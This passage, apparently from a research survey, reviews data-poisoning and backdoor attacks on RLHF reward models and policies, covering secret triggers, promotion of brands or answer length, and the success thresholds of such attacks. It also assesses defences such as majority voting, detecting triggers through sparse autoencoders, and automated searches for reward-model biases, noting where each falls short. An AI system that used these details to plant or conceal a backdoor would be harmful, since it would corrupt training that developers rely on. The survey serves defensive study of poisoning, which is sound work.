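Baumgärtner and colleagues also examined when poisoning one stage would be enough. Every attack succeeded if the fine-tuned policy already produced the replies the attacker wanted more than 5.3% of the time, so they suggest that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would need a policy above that level. A policy below 5.3% is not necessarily safe, though, because six of the 18 successful attacks started below that level, including the one that rewarded praise for refugees on HH-RLHF.

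A separately trained reward model can also favour the attacker's attribute by accident. *Alignment Tampering* tested four outside reward models that, in matched pairs, more often preferred the response without the word "AI". During best-of-N sampling, all four gave higher average rewards to responses containing the word, probably because those responses were better in other ways. An attacker who puts a brand into unusually good answers could benefit similarly. Separate sources also don't protect DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

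### Limiting and outvoting annotators

Wu and colleagues proposed two changes to how developers collect comparisons, but tested neither. One is to split the work among many annotators. The safety data had 70 annotators, and four of them could poison nearly 6% of it. Keeping the share of any four below 0.3%, the poisoning rate at which the promotion attack succeeded, would take more than 1,300 annotators. Splitting the work limits what a few bribed annotators can do, but an attacker who can open fake accounts can get round it.

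The second proposal is to take a majority vote on each comparison, which could also counter a secret trigger. If four of the 70 annotators are malicious and three randomly chosen annotators judge each pair, the malicious ones have a majority on about 0.7% of pairs, as in the earlier trigger example. With five votes per pair, the share falls to 0.07%.

Voting works much less well if honest annotators disagree. Suppose each honest annotator picks the better response 75% of the time. The majority is then wrong 16% of the time with three honest votes, but 44% of the time with two honest votes and one malicious vote. Voting removes many honest mistakes in this example, but it doesn't reduce the damage from the attack. The four malicious annotators add errors to 5.0% of the pairs when each pair gets three votes, compared with 4.3% when each gets one.

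Voting doesn't stop an attribute attack either. If honest annotators are indifferent to length and the four malicious ones always choose the longer response, longer responses win 52.9% of comparisons with one vote per pair and 54.3% with three. In a model with length as its only feature, the weight on length rises from 0.11 to 0.17. The weights on honest preferences grow by about the same factor, so length has roughly the same relative influence as before.

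Majority voting is therefore most useful when the attacker has to reverse a choice nearly everyone agrees on, such as refusing to help with a violent crime. Many trigger attacks have to do this, as do attacks that degrade performance on easy questions.

If the attacker injects comparisons, honest voters may agree with the labels. About half of Baumgärtner and colleagues' poisoned comparisons paired a reply expressing the attacker's chosen sentiment with one that annotators had rejected. Even clean reward models preferred the attacker's reply in most of these pairs. If people judged these pairs similarly, a vote would confirm most of their labels. Voting does not help against Jian and Yang's altered images, because their labels are correct.

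### Looking for a trigger inside the reward model

A defender can also examine the trained reward model instead of its data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* does this for Rando and Tramèr's poisoned 7B reward model, using a sparse autoencoder. This small network translates the model's internal activations into 16,384 features, few of which are active at once.

They first trained a classifier to recognise pairs whose ranking the trigger had reversed. It was right 92.7% of the time on HH-RLHF when it used the sparse features, but only 54.3% of the time when it used the raw activations.

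An accuracy of 92.7% would still produce many false alarms in ordinary use. If the classifier makes mistakes equally often with and without the trigger, and one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, only about one alarm in 80 is correct. The researchers also tested the trigger word only on the poisoned model. A clean reward model might set off the same alarm because the word is unusual.

They then tried to undo the reversal. For each feature j, they calculated

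score(j) = average activation with the trigger − average activation without it

and suppressed the 200 features with the highest scores. This restored 95.1% of the reversed preferences, while 95.6% of the preferences on ordinary prompts stayed correct. Suppressing 200 random features restored only 14.1%, so the choice of features mattered. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, from 41.8% to 41.3%.

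A second method adds a learned correction to the reward without changing the network. The correction is a weighted sum of the features, trained to restore reversed preferences and stay near zero on ordinary pairs. It restored 91.5% of preferences on a test of truthfulness but only 21.3% on HH-RLHF. The low HH-RLHF result may be because the trigger activates the same features for both responses, so the correction adds the same amount to both rewards and leaves the margin unchanged. Suppressing the features, by contrast, acts before the network combines the trigger with the content of the response.

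Both methods needed examples containing the trigger, but a developer who already knew the trigger could delete the comparisons that contain it and retrain. The researchers tested some variations that were absent from the calibration data, but only for phrases added to responses and for paraphrases, and on a different reward model. Accuracy in detecting the added phrases fell from 93.9% to 83.1% when the wording was new, and accuracy on paraphrases fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model wrote them. The researchers left detection without prior knowledge of the attack to future work and didn't train a policy with the repaired reward model.

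### Searching for an unknown trigger

Most work on finding unknown triggers has examined policies. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest with five poisoned chat models. For each model, teams had to find a string that, when added to every prompt, made the answers as harmful as possible according to a reward model. Answers from one chat model had an average reward of 2.78 without an added string, −0.50 with random strings and −12.09 with the planted trigger.

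The reward model scored each answer against the prompt without the added string. Even a reward model with its own trigger should be able to judge answers this way, because it behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Another weakness of the search is that many strings can make a language model misbehave even though nobody planted them. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats separating the contestants' best strings from the real triggers as a distinct problem. Its method for finding triggers relies on each trigger producing a particular, highly probable response, but the triggers in the contest made the models more harmful in general and had no such response.

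*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses one of the contest's models to show why triggers are hard to find from a model's activations. It compares 313 harmful requests with 313 harmless ones of similar structure, and notes that real prompts would be noisier and more varied.

The same kind of search should be easier on a reward model, because it doesn't require generating any answers. A developer could take pairs whose better response is known and look for a string that makes the model score the worse response higher in many of them. None of these studies tried it. This search might find a secret word, but a trigger that is an ordinary topic would need a different search.

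### Searching for a planted attribute

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for unwanted attributes without access to a reward model's data or weights. A language model reads sample responses with their rewards and suggests attributes that might explain the scores. Other language models rewrite responses to add or remove each attribute while changing as little else as possible. An attribute A counts as a bias if

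R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5

where R(A) is the average rise in reward when the attribute is present, and J(A) is how often a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the response that has it. The search keeps the strongest candidates, generates variations and tests them again.

The search produced 17 candidate preferences across 20 topics on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, and a final test confirmed 10 of them. For example, the model preferred three spaces between words in answers about politics. It also preferred lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mix of prompts, so testing one topic at a time can reveal preferences that a general test misses.

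The researchers also used the method to look for biases that they had injected on purpose, which is closer to detecting an attack. But the search starts from attributes in the sampled responses, and they found the reward for triple spacing only because one sample happened to contain a typing error. A planted brand may never appear in the sample. If responses mention it as rarely as the clean Qwen-1.5-14B mentioned Tesla, a sample of 1,000 has only a 21% chance of containing a mention. The judge also has to rate the attribute as undesirable, and it might not do so for a brand name in an otherwise good answer.

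Access to a model's internals can make a planted bias harder to find. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent tried to identify biases that researchers had planted in language models, and a judge scored its findings from 1 to 5. Tools that used the models' internals helped the agent find a racial bias but made it worse at finding an age bias. For one model with an age bias, the agent scored at least 3 in every attempt without these tools. When it could alter the model's activations, it scored 1 every time because it pursued a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested age.

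Several other methods remove a reward model's biases once someone has identified them, but their tests used accidental biases:

- *RewardExplainer* (2026) found six likely biases from 50 pairs of responses, then fine-tuned reward models to resist them.
- Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, suppressed features linked to formatting in six reward models. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the test questions where style was most misleading.
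- Fein and colleagues reduced simple biases by adjusting the reward model's internal representation, using few labelled examples, but other biases resisted the adjustment.

These methods might also work on a planted preference for length, because developers already look for length bias. They are less likely to help with a preference for a particular brand, which developers would have to suspect first.

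### Goals without a tested defence

None of these studies tested a defence against an attacker who chooses comparisons to make a reward model worse everywhere. *SAFER* mentions several methods, including COBRA and fDPO, that filter poor-quality preference data using simple rules or groups of models. The result for rDPO suggests that methods built for random errors may not work when an attacker picks the labels.

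The repair that worked against a secret trigger required the defender to know the trigger. A defender can't distinguish such an attack from an unusual but honest preference using the labels alone, and so needs outside evidence, such as votes from independent annotators. None of these studies measured how well those votes work against a real poisoning attempt.

Researchers have only partly tested defences against attribute attacks. Using separate data sources worked in a simulation with named entities, but nobody tried it against RankPoison, which promotes longer answers. Defences against promotion by label flips have been tested most directly, but all three failed in the language model setting. Yang and colleagues' certificates can rule out some attacks of this kind without filtering, but only for fixed features and a target the defender can name.
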